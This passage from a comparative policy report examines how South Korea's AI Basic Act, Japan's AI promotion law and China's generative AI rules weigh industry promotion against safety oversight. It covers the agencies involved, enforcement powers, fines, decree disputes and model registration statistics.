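| 37 | Money for the AI industry | Promotion |
| 40, 42–43 | Investigations, criminal penalties, fines | Enforcement |

The promotional chapter now has 17 articles, three of which the Assembly added after passing the law. Only six articles put duties on companies, and under Article 35 companies are merely asked to try to assess how a system affects people's rights.

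The duties apply to generative AI, high-impact AI and the largest models. Companies that offer generative AI have to tell users they are using it and label what it produces.

An AI system is high-impact if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and a company uses it in one of the areas that the Act names. These are energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear safety, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, government decisions about the public, and the assessment of school pupils. The government can add areas by decree. A company first decides whether its own system is high-impact and can ask the ministry to confirm this, which takes 30 days, or 60 if the ministry extends the period. The provider of a high-impact system needs a plan for managing risks, measures to protect users, and people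 who supervise the system.

Article 32 sets a separate safety duty for the largest models, which is to find and reduce risks and deal with incidents. According to Digital Today, a Korean news site, the duty applies only if a model was trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, uses state-of-the-art technology, and could broadly and seriously affect people's basic rights. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties on models is 10²⁵, a tenth of Korea's. Even if a model is large enough, people could disagree about whether it meets the third condition. A single system can be subject to both sets of duties, which the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes as confusing.

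The Minister of Science and ICT can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation, and a company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $21,000), according to Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*. A company that neglects its safety duties but then obeys the order pays no fine. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* contrasts this with the EU's law, which has much higher penalties and bans some uses of AI.

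The small fine matters less than it seems if companies take the order seriously, because a month off the market would cost a large AI service far more than 30 million won. But the Act relies on companies respecting the order, and the fine would hardly deter a foreign developer with little business in Korea from ignoring it.

### One ministry and the bodies around it

The Ministry of Science and ICT has a dual mandate to regulate and promote AI. It writes the decree that sets out the Act's details, confirms which systems are high-impact, investigates companies and fines them. It also funds AI research, supports Korean model developers and manages the government's purchases of AI chips. Its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, led LG's AI research laboratory before joining the government and is now also a deputy prime minister, so he outranks most of the ministers who might object to his decisions. In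 November 2026 the ministry set out rules that exempt AI data centres of up to 50 megawatts outside the Seoul region from a power-grid impact assessment, according to *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화* (박, 2026).

Five other bodies could push back.

The National AI Strategy Committee is the nearest thing to a tie-breaker, because the president chairs it and it votes on policy for the whole government. It was previously called the National AI Committee, and according to a commentary published by IAPP, the new name reflects a shift from oversight towards economic growth. The committee's full meeting on 6 November 2026 was its first in more than eight months (ETNews, 2026). The vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, ran the meeting. He previously led AI research at Naver, a Korean internet company that develops its own models. The committee can set principles, but it meets too rarely to settle a dispute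 about one company's product.

Between meetings, the president's senior secretary for AI, Lee Hae-min, chairs a council of each ministry's AI officers. At the first council meeting Lee chaired, in October, Lee complained that barriers between ministries slow down good policies (박, 2026, *이해민 AI수석 "부처 간 칸막이 없애야"…CAIO협의회 첫 주재*). It would be a different matter if a ministry had a good reason to slow something down.

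The Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, has the most independent power. It enforces its own law, can impose fines under it, and does not need the science ministry's consent to act. In February 2025, almost a year before the AI Basic Act took effect, it got the Chinese company DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its chatbot in Korea while it fixed privacy problems. In August 2025 it fined SK Telecom, a phone company, about 135 billion won over a data leak, about 4,500 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act.

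The commission has also gained a say over how companies develop AI. Until now, firms that needed original recordings or video containing personal data could try out certain services only in a regulatory sandbox. In May 2026, for example, the science ministry let the developers of a trauma-care system film unconscious patients in emergency rooms and ask for their consent afterwards. 권 (2026), a patent attorney, points out in the column *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* that the patients had never applied to join a sandbox. On 20 August the Assembly amended the privacy law so that companies may develop AI with personal data they lawfully collected if anonymised data is not sufficient and the purpose is in the public interest. The commission must approve each use by a vote and can require stronger safeguards. This gives a concurrence right to a regulator with no duty to promote AI. The amendment takes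 effect six months after it is promulgated, so it is too early to know whether the commission will refuse anyone.

South Korea's National Human Rights Commission can only advise, but a ministry that rejects its advice must give reasons. An early version of the AI bill included the principle of permitting new technology first and regulating it later. The commission urged the Assembly in 2023 to delete this principle, as did civil-society groups, and the final Act omits it.

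South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute in the science ministry's network. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act now gives it a legal basis, which Congress has never given the American testing centre. The institute researches and evaluates risks but cannot give companies orders, so worrying results go to the science ministry, which also wants the models to succeed.

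### The decree and the year without fines

The most important test of the combined law came before it took effect, when companies and campaigners fought over the text of the decree that would set most of its details. The ministry took a draft to the strategy committee on 8 September 2025 and promised "minimum necessary regulation", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. In November it invited public comments for 40 days, until 22 December, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*.

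Businesses asked the government to suspend the duties altogether. Civil-society groups objected that the duties might not cover hospitals, employers and banks that used someone else's AI on the public, because these could count as "users", who have no duties. According to MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025), five subjects drew most of the objections: who counts as an AI business, transparency, safety, the procedure for confirming high-impact AI, and the duties of companies that provide it. These subjects cover nearly all of the Act's binding provisions.

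The ministry announced its decision on 24 December, two days after comments closed. Despite the companies' objections, it refused to suspend the duties and kept the decree largely as drafted. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that it did promise them flexible enforcement and a pause in fines.

The pause lasts at least a year. During that time the ministry will generally not investigate or fine companies, except after serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations, according to the US International Trade Administration. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* adds that officials may extend the pause, depending on international standards and the state of the market. Meanwhile, companies can ask a help desk whether the Act applies to them. The ministry runs the desk through the Korea Software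 Industry Association, so this first advice comes from the regulated industry's own trade body.

A ministry document quoted in IAPP's commentary describes the pause as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". That is true of fines, but the duties already bind companies, and a company that ignores them may find its conduct harder to defend if a victim sues. Products sold during the pause also get no lasting exemption. The ministry can begin to enforce the duties against every product on the day the pause ends, whereas in the EU a high-risk system that goes on sale before the new starting date can stay exempt for years.

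Its weakness is that the ministry can also prolong it. The EU could move its dates only after the Commission made a proposal and Parliament and the governments voted. Each institution had to defend its position in public. In Korea, the same officials who fund the industry can decide to wait another year. By this report's test the conflict is postponed, although the ministry did decide part of the substance by keeping the duties.

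Amazon Web Services, a large seller of cloud computing in Korea, has praised the country's preference for guidance over punishment in the law's first year as a reference for other governments (심 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). AWS would have to comply with the law, so it has an obvious reason to like light enforcement. Still, a first year of guidance could be useful if the ministry uses it to clarify the rules.

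### A law under repair

The rules are not yet clear enough. In March 2026, two months after the Act took effect, the ministry set up a group of about 50 people to propose reforms. The group has separate sections for academics and lawyers, for industry, and for civil society. A smaller team has been drafting clauses since September, aiming for reform in the last quarter of the year. ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026) quotes an official saying that the team may write two versions of a clause if the sections disagree sharply. Someone would then have to choose between them, and that may be the ministry, which convened the group.

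It is still unclear which businesses the Act covers, and bank loans are one example. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, told a seminar on 16 November that the Act applies to businesses that "provide" AI. A bank that builds its own program to screen loan applicants provides loans, and only its staff use the program. The bank could therefore argue that the Act does not apply and that it need not tell applicants about the AI, so a rejected applicant would not know there was anything to challenge. Kang claimed only that the text leaves room for this argument, not that it is correct, according to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

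Eighteen days earlier the Federation of Korean Industries, the country's main lobby for big business, had asked for 19 changes to the Act. Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) reports that one of its complaints was that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI for customers. The Act had been in force for ten months, and the federation was objecting to a burden that, on another reading of the law, some of its members could avoid. Kang raised similar doubts about insurance pricing, automated investing, and decisions about staff after they have been hired. It is also unclear how much an AI program's score has to influence a human decision before the program counts as high-impact.

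Lawmakers have not waited for the ministry. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026 they introduced nine bills to amend the Act, which 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, describes. Several would tighten it:

- A bill from the conservative opposition would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety.
- One from the governing Democratic Party would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do.
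- The left-wing Progressive Party wants AI that assigns work and manages staff to count as high-impact.

Others would loosen it, for example by dropping the labelling duty when AI has only changed a picture's background or colours. The bills do not split neatly along party lines, since the conservatives proposed one of the strictest.

Most of the amendments passed so far promote AI. One that took effect on 21 July directs public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, and supports people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). Another, in October, requires the builders of publicly funded training data to share it through a central hub, as Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reported. One would expect this pattern, because the promotional half of the law benefits organised groups, while the safety half protects people who may not know that an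 AI program has judged them.

On 6 November the strategy committee gave its own answer to which goal comes first by adopting a framework for all AI legislation (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Members of the current Assembly had proposed 477 laws or amendments that mention AI in 29 months, against 170 in the previous Assembly's four years, so the committee wants ministries to amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones. Rules for companies should clarify existing duties rather than add more. The government will legislate quickly only if a danger to people's lives, bodies or basic rights has become real and existing laws can't deal with it.

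That last rule suits harms that build up visibly, such as fake sexual images, but it works badly for a model that could help someone attack a power station, because the danger may go unnoticed until the attack. The committee left room for further measures. The AI Basic Act does not apply to defence and national security, so the committee will first consider a separate law for them. It also created a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to find ten additions to the national action plan, and another on cyber-resilience, with a deadline in March.

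The committee will check ministries' bills against the framework. This gives South Korea a coordination mechanism it lacked when the Act passed, but the mechanism favours companies when the evidence of harm is incomplete. Members of parliament can still propose bills that conflict with the framework.

### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's Diet passed the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. As its name suggests, the Act is about promoting AI. Article 1 starts from AI's importance to Japan's economy and society (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), and Articles 11 to 17 list what the government should do. According to the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025), Article 12 covers data centres and shared facilities, Article 13 guidelines that match international standards, Articles 14 and 15 skills and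 education, and Article 17 international rules.

Safety depends mostly on Article 16, which lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests and then guide and advise the businesses concerned. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures. Ministers can advise a company that does not cooperate and publish information about it, but the Act contains no penalties, as Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* explains. Binding rules come from privacy, competition, copyright and product safety laws, which their own regulators enforce.

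Japanese ministers cannot threaten companies with penalties as Korean officials can under their act. But they also have no grace period to cite as a reason for inaction, so they can start questioning a company the same day it behaves badly. In January 2026, when users of the chatbot Grok were turning photographs of real people into sexual images, the Cabinet Office asked X, the social network that offers it, to correct the problem. Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible, said the government would consider every option. X did restrict the feature, but regulators in Britain, the EU and elsewhere were also pressing it, some of them with the power to fine it, so the episode does not show that advice alone would have been enough.

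Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters is in charge of AI policy. The prime minister chairs it and every cabinet minister is a member, according to the Cabinet Office. It can ask ministries for cooperation. The headquarters first met in September 2025 and drafted the AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted on 23 December. The plan includes generative AI tools for 100,000 public servants and more than ¥1 trillion of investment in AI, according to Timewell, a Japanese company that writes about AI policy. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has called such spending "crisis-management investment", presenting AI promotion as part of national security, much as officials in Washington do.

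Japan has had an AI Safety Institute since February 2024. It belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which is part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), and a council of more than ten ministries and agencies steers it. This spreads the institute's knowledge across government, and interior or health officials have reason to ask questions that industry officials might not. But a body that many ministries share may have no minister who will fight for its findings. METI also housed Japan's nuclear regulator until after the Fukushima accident. The arrangement is less dangerous for AI because the institute does not issue licences, but this also makes its warnings easy to ignore.

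As models became more capable, Japan added testers and guidance. The Basic Plan would expand the institute towards 200 staff, about the size of its British counterpart. On 31 March 2026 METI and the communications ministry published version 1.2 of their AI guidelines for business, with 42 pages of main text and 185 of annexes. This version is the first to cover AI agents and "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. The guidelines remain voluntary.

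In May the governing Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) argued for a shift from "More or Less Regulation" to "Designing Trust". "Designing Trust" could cover almost anything, but the paper is mostly about industrial strength, including robots, industry-specific AI, electricity and Japan's place in the supply chain. None of these changes added a penalty to the Act or gave anyone the power to hold back a model.

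### What happens when the goals collide

| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the law | Ministry of Science and ICT | Cabinet Office, with METI and other ministries |
| Who can overrule a ministry | The president, through the strategy committee | The prime minister, through the Strategic Headquarters |
| Duties on companies | Transparency, high-impact AI, the largest models | Cooperate with government measures |
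| Strongest step against a company | An order to stop, then a fine of up to 30 million won | Publishing information about it |
| Home of the testers | A research institute funded through the science ministry | An agency of METI |

The practical difference appears when the government receives a warning. For example, the safety institute might find, a week before a model's release, that the model gives useful help with attacks on power grids. The developer might respond that a month's delay would lose it a large export contract.

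In South Korea, officials must first decide whether the model meets the three conditions for Article 32. If it does, the science minister can order the developer to reduce the risk. The minister, who has also been supporting Korean developers, would have to weigh the contract against the risk without help from other ministries. The minister does not have to consult the ministries responsible for energy or the police, so the president's committee would probably never hear of the case unless one of those ministries found out. During the pause in enforcement, a danger that has not yet hurt anybody may not count as an exception.

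In Japan the warning would reach more people, because many ministries share the institute and all their ministers sit in the headquarters. The prime minister could quickly settle a dispute between them, but could only decide what advice to give. If the developer released the model anyway, the government could publish that fact and look for another law the company had broken.

South Korea's government has the power to issue orders, but that power sits with the department that has the most reason not to use it. Japan brings the ministries together but gives them no such power. A government could adopt Korean-style orders and also require that any serious warning go to a body on which the ministries responsible for the victims have a vote.

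### One law or two?

The best argument for a combined law is that it can pass. The promotion measures give companies and their allies in parliament a reason to support duties that they would fight in a separate bill, and the Korean vote of 260 to 1 supports this. Britain has promised a bill on frontier models since 2024 but has not introduced one, and American bills have repeatedly stalled. South Korea has a safety institute with a legal basis and a list of duties in force, which is more than most countries have, even if the duties are unenforced.

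A single law also gives everyone one set of definitions. A start-up can find out from the same text what help it may get and what its obligations are, and courts don't have to reconcile two statutes. This can prevent disputes like the EU's over whether machinery belonged under the AI Act or under its own safety law. In South Korea, the benefit has been smaller than the theory suggests, because lawyers and business groups still disagree about whom the Act covers, and other laws on privacy, medical devices and product safety apply alongside it.

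Opponents of a combined law worry that the compromise needed to pass it also weakens it. In their view, legislators settle on small fines to win both sides' votes, and nobody insists on enforcement, because the industry got its subsidies on the first day and the public can't see what it is missing. Defenders reply that the Assembly can strengthen a weak duty later, and could raise the fine to 3% of turnover with a short amendment, without reopening the whole debate. That is true, but none of the amendments passed so far raised the penalties, and the strategy committee's November framework discourages new duties.

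Defenders also point out that South Korea's market is small enough for foreign developers to give up. Most of the strongest models come from the United States and China, and Korean firms depend on them. If Seoul threatened the developers with heavy fines, they might keep their products out of the country. This is a reason for modest penalties, but it would apply equally to a separate safety law, so it is not a reason to put the penalties in the same act as the subsidies.

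The law's design is also a problem. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) warns that one weak part could undermine the whole law. Its publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a Washington think tank that usually favours light regulation. The paper recommends dropping the computing threshold, because computing power does not reliably predict danger. It also recommends that the AI Safety Institute test systems already in use in sensitive sectors and publish its findings, and that each ministry set measurable targets for AI in its own field.

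Testing AI systems in use and publishing the findings would strengthen the Korean system, because outsiders could then see when the ministry ignored a warning. South Korea should still keep its computing threshold. Developers know roughly how much computing they have used before they release a model, so a threshold can trigger checks in time, whereas tests of systems in use happen only after the public has been exposed. The threshold would miss a small but dangerous model, which is a good reason to use both.

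Critics can still object that the science ministry regulates the developers it funds. If the multitask model is right, officials whose minister judges success by investment and new models will find reasons to extend a grace period. The Assembly could keep the Act but give an independent body, such as the privacy commission, the Article 40 powers to investigate companies and order them to stop violations. The commission already has investigators and a record of large fines, and from 2027 it will have a vote on which personal data may be used to train AI. Moving enforcement would, however, lose some of the ministry's knowledge of the developers.

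## How does China balance AI development against control?

Unlike South Korea, China has no general AI law, and it assigns promotion and regulation to different bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, writes most of the binding rules on AI, while the ministries for planning, industry and science promote growth. They rarely argue in public. The best evidence of a dispute between them is a set of rules on generative AI that the CAC drafted in April 2023 and the government loosened within three months.

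### The agencies and the leaders above them

The CAC dates from 2014 and is both a government agency and an office of the Communist Party. It first worked on content and later added data protection and cybersecurity, as Sheehan describes in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. Chinese officials use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The word also appears in their phrase for "content security", which means keeping illegal material offline. A Chinese rule on AI "security" may therefore be about hackers, criticism of the party, or both.

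On the growth side, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, steers investment in data centres and oversees an agency that is trying to build a national market in data. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the Ministry of Science and Technology funds research.

Party commissions sit above the ministries. The CAC answers to the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs and where his chief of staff, Cai Qi, also holds a post. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang coordinates the big state programmes in AI and chips through the Central Science and Technology Commission. Cai ranks fifth and Ding sixth in the party's top committee. Asia Society finds that Xi has balanced such portfolios among senior leaders instead of putting AI under a single chain of command. Control and development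 therefore each have a backer of nearly equal rank, and Xi himself may have to settle a serious clash between them. He has more power to do so than any prime minister, but outsiders do not know how often anyone asks him to.

### What changed between April and July 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Baidu, Alibaba and other Chinese companies hurried to build rivals. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for comment. The final version, called interim measures, appeared on 13 July and took effect on 15 August. The table uses Huang, Toner and colleagues' (2023) translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, and the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

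| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Work not offered to the public | No exemption | Exempt |
| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Companies take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies take effective measures to improve it on all four counts |
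| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months | Remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban, but companies must not collect unnecessary personal information |
| Addiction and over-reliance | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Security assessment | Every service for the public | Services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people |
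| Fine where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) | None |

The accuracy clause was the least realistic part of the draft. A language model produces likely words and sometimes states falsehoods confidently, so no developer could have promised true output. The clause on training data was also unrealistic. Models learn from billions of pieces of text, and *China's censors back down on generative AI*, a comment from the German research institute MERICS, reports that Chinese experts had called for major changes because guaranteeing the data would be an enormous task. Some data requirements remained. Companies must still use lawful sources, and they need consent or another legal ground to use personal information.

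The exemption for AI not offered to the public probably matters most to industry. A hospital that builds a diagnostic model for its own doctors, or a factory that uses one to find faults, does not have to seek approval under these rules. The Chinese draft already contained the words "to the public", though The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* treats them as an addition. The sentence in the draft could also have covered development work, and the final version removed that doubt. It also removed any duty under these rules for a laboratory that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in-house.

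Dropping the fine did little to weaken the state's control. Under both versions, officials first apply older laws to violations, including the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. They can also still suspend a service, which would hurt a chatbot company far more than a 100,000 yuan fine.

The new clauses on development are favorable to AI but vague. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight and promises "tolerant and cautious" supervision. Article 6 encourages the sharing of computing power and the opening of public data for training. The rules are now also based on the law on scientific and technological progress. These clauses give companies no enforceable rights, but they show provincial officials that supporting generative AI is politically safe.

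The government kept some controls and tightened others. The final rules kept the ban on content that incites subversion or separatism and added a ban on content that harms the nation's image. Companies must now report any illegal content or lawbreaking users they find to the authorities, which the draft had not required. A new article also provides for technical measures, which in practice means blocking, against foreign services that break the rules. But the final rules weakened protections for ordinary users by removing the ban on profiling and, for adults, the protection against addiction.

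### Seven signatures

The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in issuing the final rules: the NDRC, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the National Radio and Television Administration. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the CAC's role became less prominent. The China Project goes further and sees an emphasis on innovation in the order of the list, which puts the planning and science ministries before industry and police. The order is weak evidence, because the State Council, China's cabinet, normally lists its ministries that way, and the fact that they signed at all is stronger evidence.

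Sheehan reconstructs how earlier AI rules reached their final form:

1. A bureau of the CAC writes a text, with advice from outside experts who may number more than a hundred.
2. The CAC's other bureaus comment on it.
3. Other ministries comment on it.
4. The CAC publishes a draft and invites comments from companies, scholars and the public.
5. The ministries comment on the revised text.
6. The CAC issues the final rules, sometimes with other ministries as co-signatories.

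The CAC wants other ministries to co-sign its rules, and they can ask for something in return. When the market regulator co-signed the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the final text added a ban on using algorithms to stifle competition. Sheehan thinks the regulator most likely asked for it. The 2023 rules fit this pattern, since the science ministry signed them and they cite a law on science as part of their legal basis. But co-signing gives a ministry less power than a right of concurrence does, because the CAC can also issue rules alone, as it did for online content in December 2019.

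MERICS says the CAC "had to back down" because of pressure from industry and the race with the United States, which had restricted China's access to advanced chips six months before the draft. If the CAC followed the usual steps described above, the growth ministries had seen the strict draft before it was published. Perhaps they objected and the CAC ignored them, or perhaps they objected only after companies complained. Someone higher up may also have intervened. Each possibility would teach a different lesson about coordination, and the published texts are compatible with all of them.

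### Registering a model

On paper, a company that offers generative AI to the public must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The 2021 rules let companies file up to ten working days after starting a service. In practice, generative AI companies wait for their filing to be approved before a full public launch. The April draft of the generative AI rules required the assessment "before" launch, and the practice continued even though the final text omits that word.

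A company with its own model files through the CAC's local office, and the national CAC decides. A company whose app only calls a model that has already passed registers the app with the local office instead. Apps must then show users the model's name and filing number.

In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee told developers how to check their training data and models. Developers must draw at least 4,000 items at random from their training data, and human reviewers must find at least 96% of them acceptable. Developers must also write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination, stolen trade secrets and breaches of privacy. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of harmless ones. The limit on refusing harmless questions protects development, because a company could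 otherwise pass by building a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything difficult. The committee mentioned weapons and models that deceive people or copy themselves only as long-term dangers to watch.

Baidu waited a long time for approval in 2023, but most leading models since then have cleared review within weeks. For a company with a good compliance team, the delay is now probably a modest part of the regulatory burden. Filtering, testing and employing staff to keep up with what officials find sensitive may be the larger part.

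The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reports the number of cleared generative AI services every two months. The figures below come from two Yicai articles, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and, for October, from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| End of month, 2026 | Services filed nationally | Added in two months | Apps registered locally | Added in two months |
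|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 988 | 120 | 598 | 68 |
| August | 1,112 | 124 | 731 | 133 |
| October | 1,245 | 133 | 955 | 224 |

The national office clears about two services a day, a rate that has hardly changed. Local registrations more than tripled over the same months, so most of the recent growth is in apps that skip the full check. This is a sensible way to allocate inspectors if the risk comes from the model itself, but less sensible if it comes from how the model is used, as with a chatbot for lonely teenagers.

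These numbers show that clearance does not stop companies from launching products. They give little indication of how many companies it discourages, because the CAC publishes only successes, not refusals, waiting times or start-ups that gave up. The announcement for September and October also lists only one service whose filed details changed, although developers update their models constantly. Either new versions seldom need to be cleared again, or companies report them privately.

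### The law that keeps moving back

In 2023 the State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative plan (Morrison Foerster, *China*, 2023). Observers expected a first text in late 2024, but none appeared. In its 2025 plan the State Council dropped the draft law from its list of bills and mentioned only legislation for AI's "healthy development". Nobody gave a public reason. Changhao, in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, found no meaningful news of the law in the year-end reports of the legislature's committees.

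Scholars had meanwhile drafted their own versions of an AI law, which have no legal force. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compare two of them, one that would create a centralised, precautionary system and one that would create a more flexible system with tiers of risk. The CAC and the growth ministries faced much the same choice in 2023, except that a law would be harder to revise than interim measures.

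While the law was pending, the government promoted AI on a much larger scale. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 directs ministries and provinces, coordinated by the NDRC, to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and other fields. It aims for more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Officials can measure progress towards these targets, so the multitask model predicts that they will put more effort into them than into safety goals that aren't quantified.

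Two months later the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, and added an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. This is the law's first mention of AI safety, but the article puts no duties on companies. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for the worst violations to 10 million yuan. Because the generative AI rules rely on this law for their penalties, the legislature restored some of the threat of penalties that the CAC had given up in 2023, at a much higher level.

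The AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 contains the fullest official list of AI's dangers. The standards committee and the national computer emergency centre revised it a year later under the CAC's guidance. The second version, which is voluntary, grades risks and covers cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In 2026 the government added narrower rules. In April the CAC and four other agencies regulated AI companions, services that imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. By October one AI companion service had completed its filing. According to the University of Cologne, Chinese regulators now treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. Another set of rules, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, organises ethics review of AI research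 and provides for services that help companies get through it. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for regulatory sandboxes and "trigger-based regulation", under which officials intervene only after a company crosses a set threshold. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang takes this as proof that law plays a larger part in Chinese technology policy than people usually assume.

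The general law is also back on the agenda, though not close to passing. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), an interview with two Chinese legal scholars, reports that in May the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation. The legislature's plan for the year put it only in the preparatory category, to be considered when circumstances allow. The planning ministry, the NDRC, then promised faster work in July, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), and again on 3 November, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The source of these promises may be significant, since the NDRC is in charge of growth. One of the interviewed scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the law to put innovation first, but also to raise algorithm filing and security assessments from agency rules to a higher legal rank, which would make the CAC's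 powers harder to bargain away. For now China has postponed the conflict over the general law, as Britain has.

### Pragmatism, censorship or industrial policy?

One of the main conclusions scholars draw from this record is that Chinese leaders adjust pragmatically, tightening control when they feel strong and loosening it when they fall behind. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides the years since 2017 into a period of investment with few rules, a crackdown from 2020 to late 2022, a period of catching up, and a "Crossroads Era" that began in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could compete with American laboratories. The 2023 retreat fits this pattern, since it came soon after the release of ChatGPT made clear how far behind China was. The pattern also implies that success should bring stricter rules, but the evidence since DeepSeek is mixed. The government has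 regulated AI companions and raised fines, but it has also launched AI Plus and left the general law unfinished.

Another conclusion is that the rules mainly concern censorship and do little to address other dangers. In The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment contrasts California's law, under which companies plan for a loss of control or mass deaths, with Chinese rules that focus more on information control and data protection. The test questions for filing and the exemption for models that never reach the public support this conclusion. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* adds that the censorship can remain in a Chinese model after foreign companies adapt it.

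But censorship cannot explain all of the rules. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms protect delivery drivers from punishing schedules, after a magazine exposé caused a public outcry. The rules on AI companions deal with loneliness and dependence. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) calls information control a central goal of all three early sets of AI rules but finds many other provisions in them. The governance framework shows that officials know about the most extreme dangers, and *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the new Chinese network of safety institutes a pivotal development. But neither the framework nor the network can make a company do anything, and China's rules on whether a chatbot may help to build a weapon are voluntary, unlike its rules on what a chatbot may say about the party.

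In the third account, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) argues that the rules offer the public little protection and serve to enable the industry, because they inform companies about what the state wants and coordinate support for it. The 2023 clauses fit this account closely, including the dropped ban on profiling. Zhang (2023) criticized the approach in a newspaper column, warning that shielding large technology firms from accountability could entrench them and eventually stifle innovation. The University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang* adds that by the time top policymakers notice the harm, it may be too late to reverse it. The filing system is the weak point of this account, because a government that wanted only to help its companies would not have kept Baidu waiting for half a year during a race with OpenAI.

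The clause-by-clause comparison suggests how much each account explains. The government gave up almost nothing that affected the party's hold on public opinion. It made concessions on accuracy, data and fines, which companies were complaining about. No powerful ministry defended users' privacy and well-being, and those protections quietly shrank until cases of emotional dependence drew attention to part of the problem. Censorship and growth can therefore coexist fairly easily in China, because a company can filter its chatbot and still sell it. A rule against dangerous abilities would be harder to reconcile with growth, since it might mean holding back a strong model.

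### Judging disputes that nobody records

Chinese ministries keep their disputes private, whereas officials in Washington leak theirs to reporters and the institutions in Brussels publish their opposing positions. Scholars have to infer the disagreement by comparing a draft rule with the final version, which they can do only when the CAC publishes a draft. If the NDRC blocks a rule before then, there is nothing to compare, so scholars see only the cases in which a proposed control reached a public draft. The lack of public dispute also does not mean that the ministries agree. The general AI law may have disappeared from the 2025 plan because ministries could not agree, because leaders preferred to wait, or because the drafters found the subject too hard.

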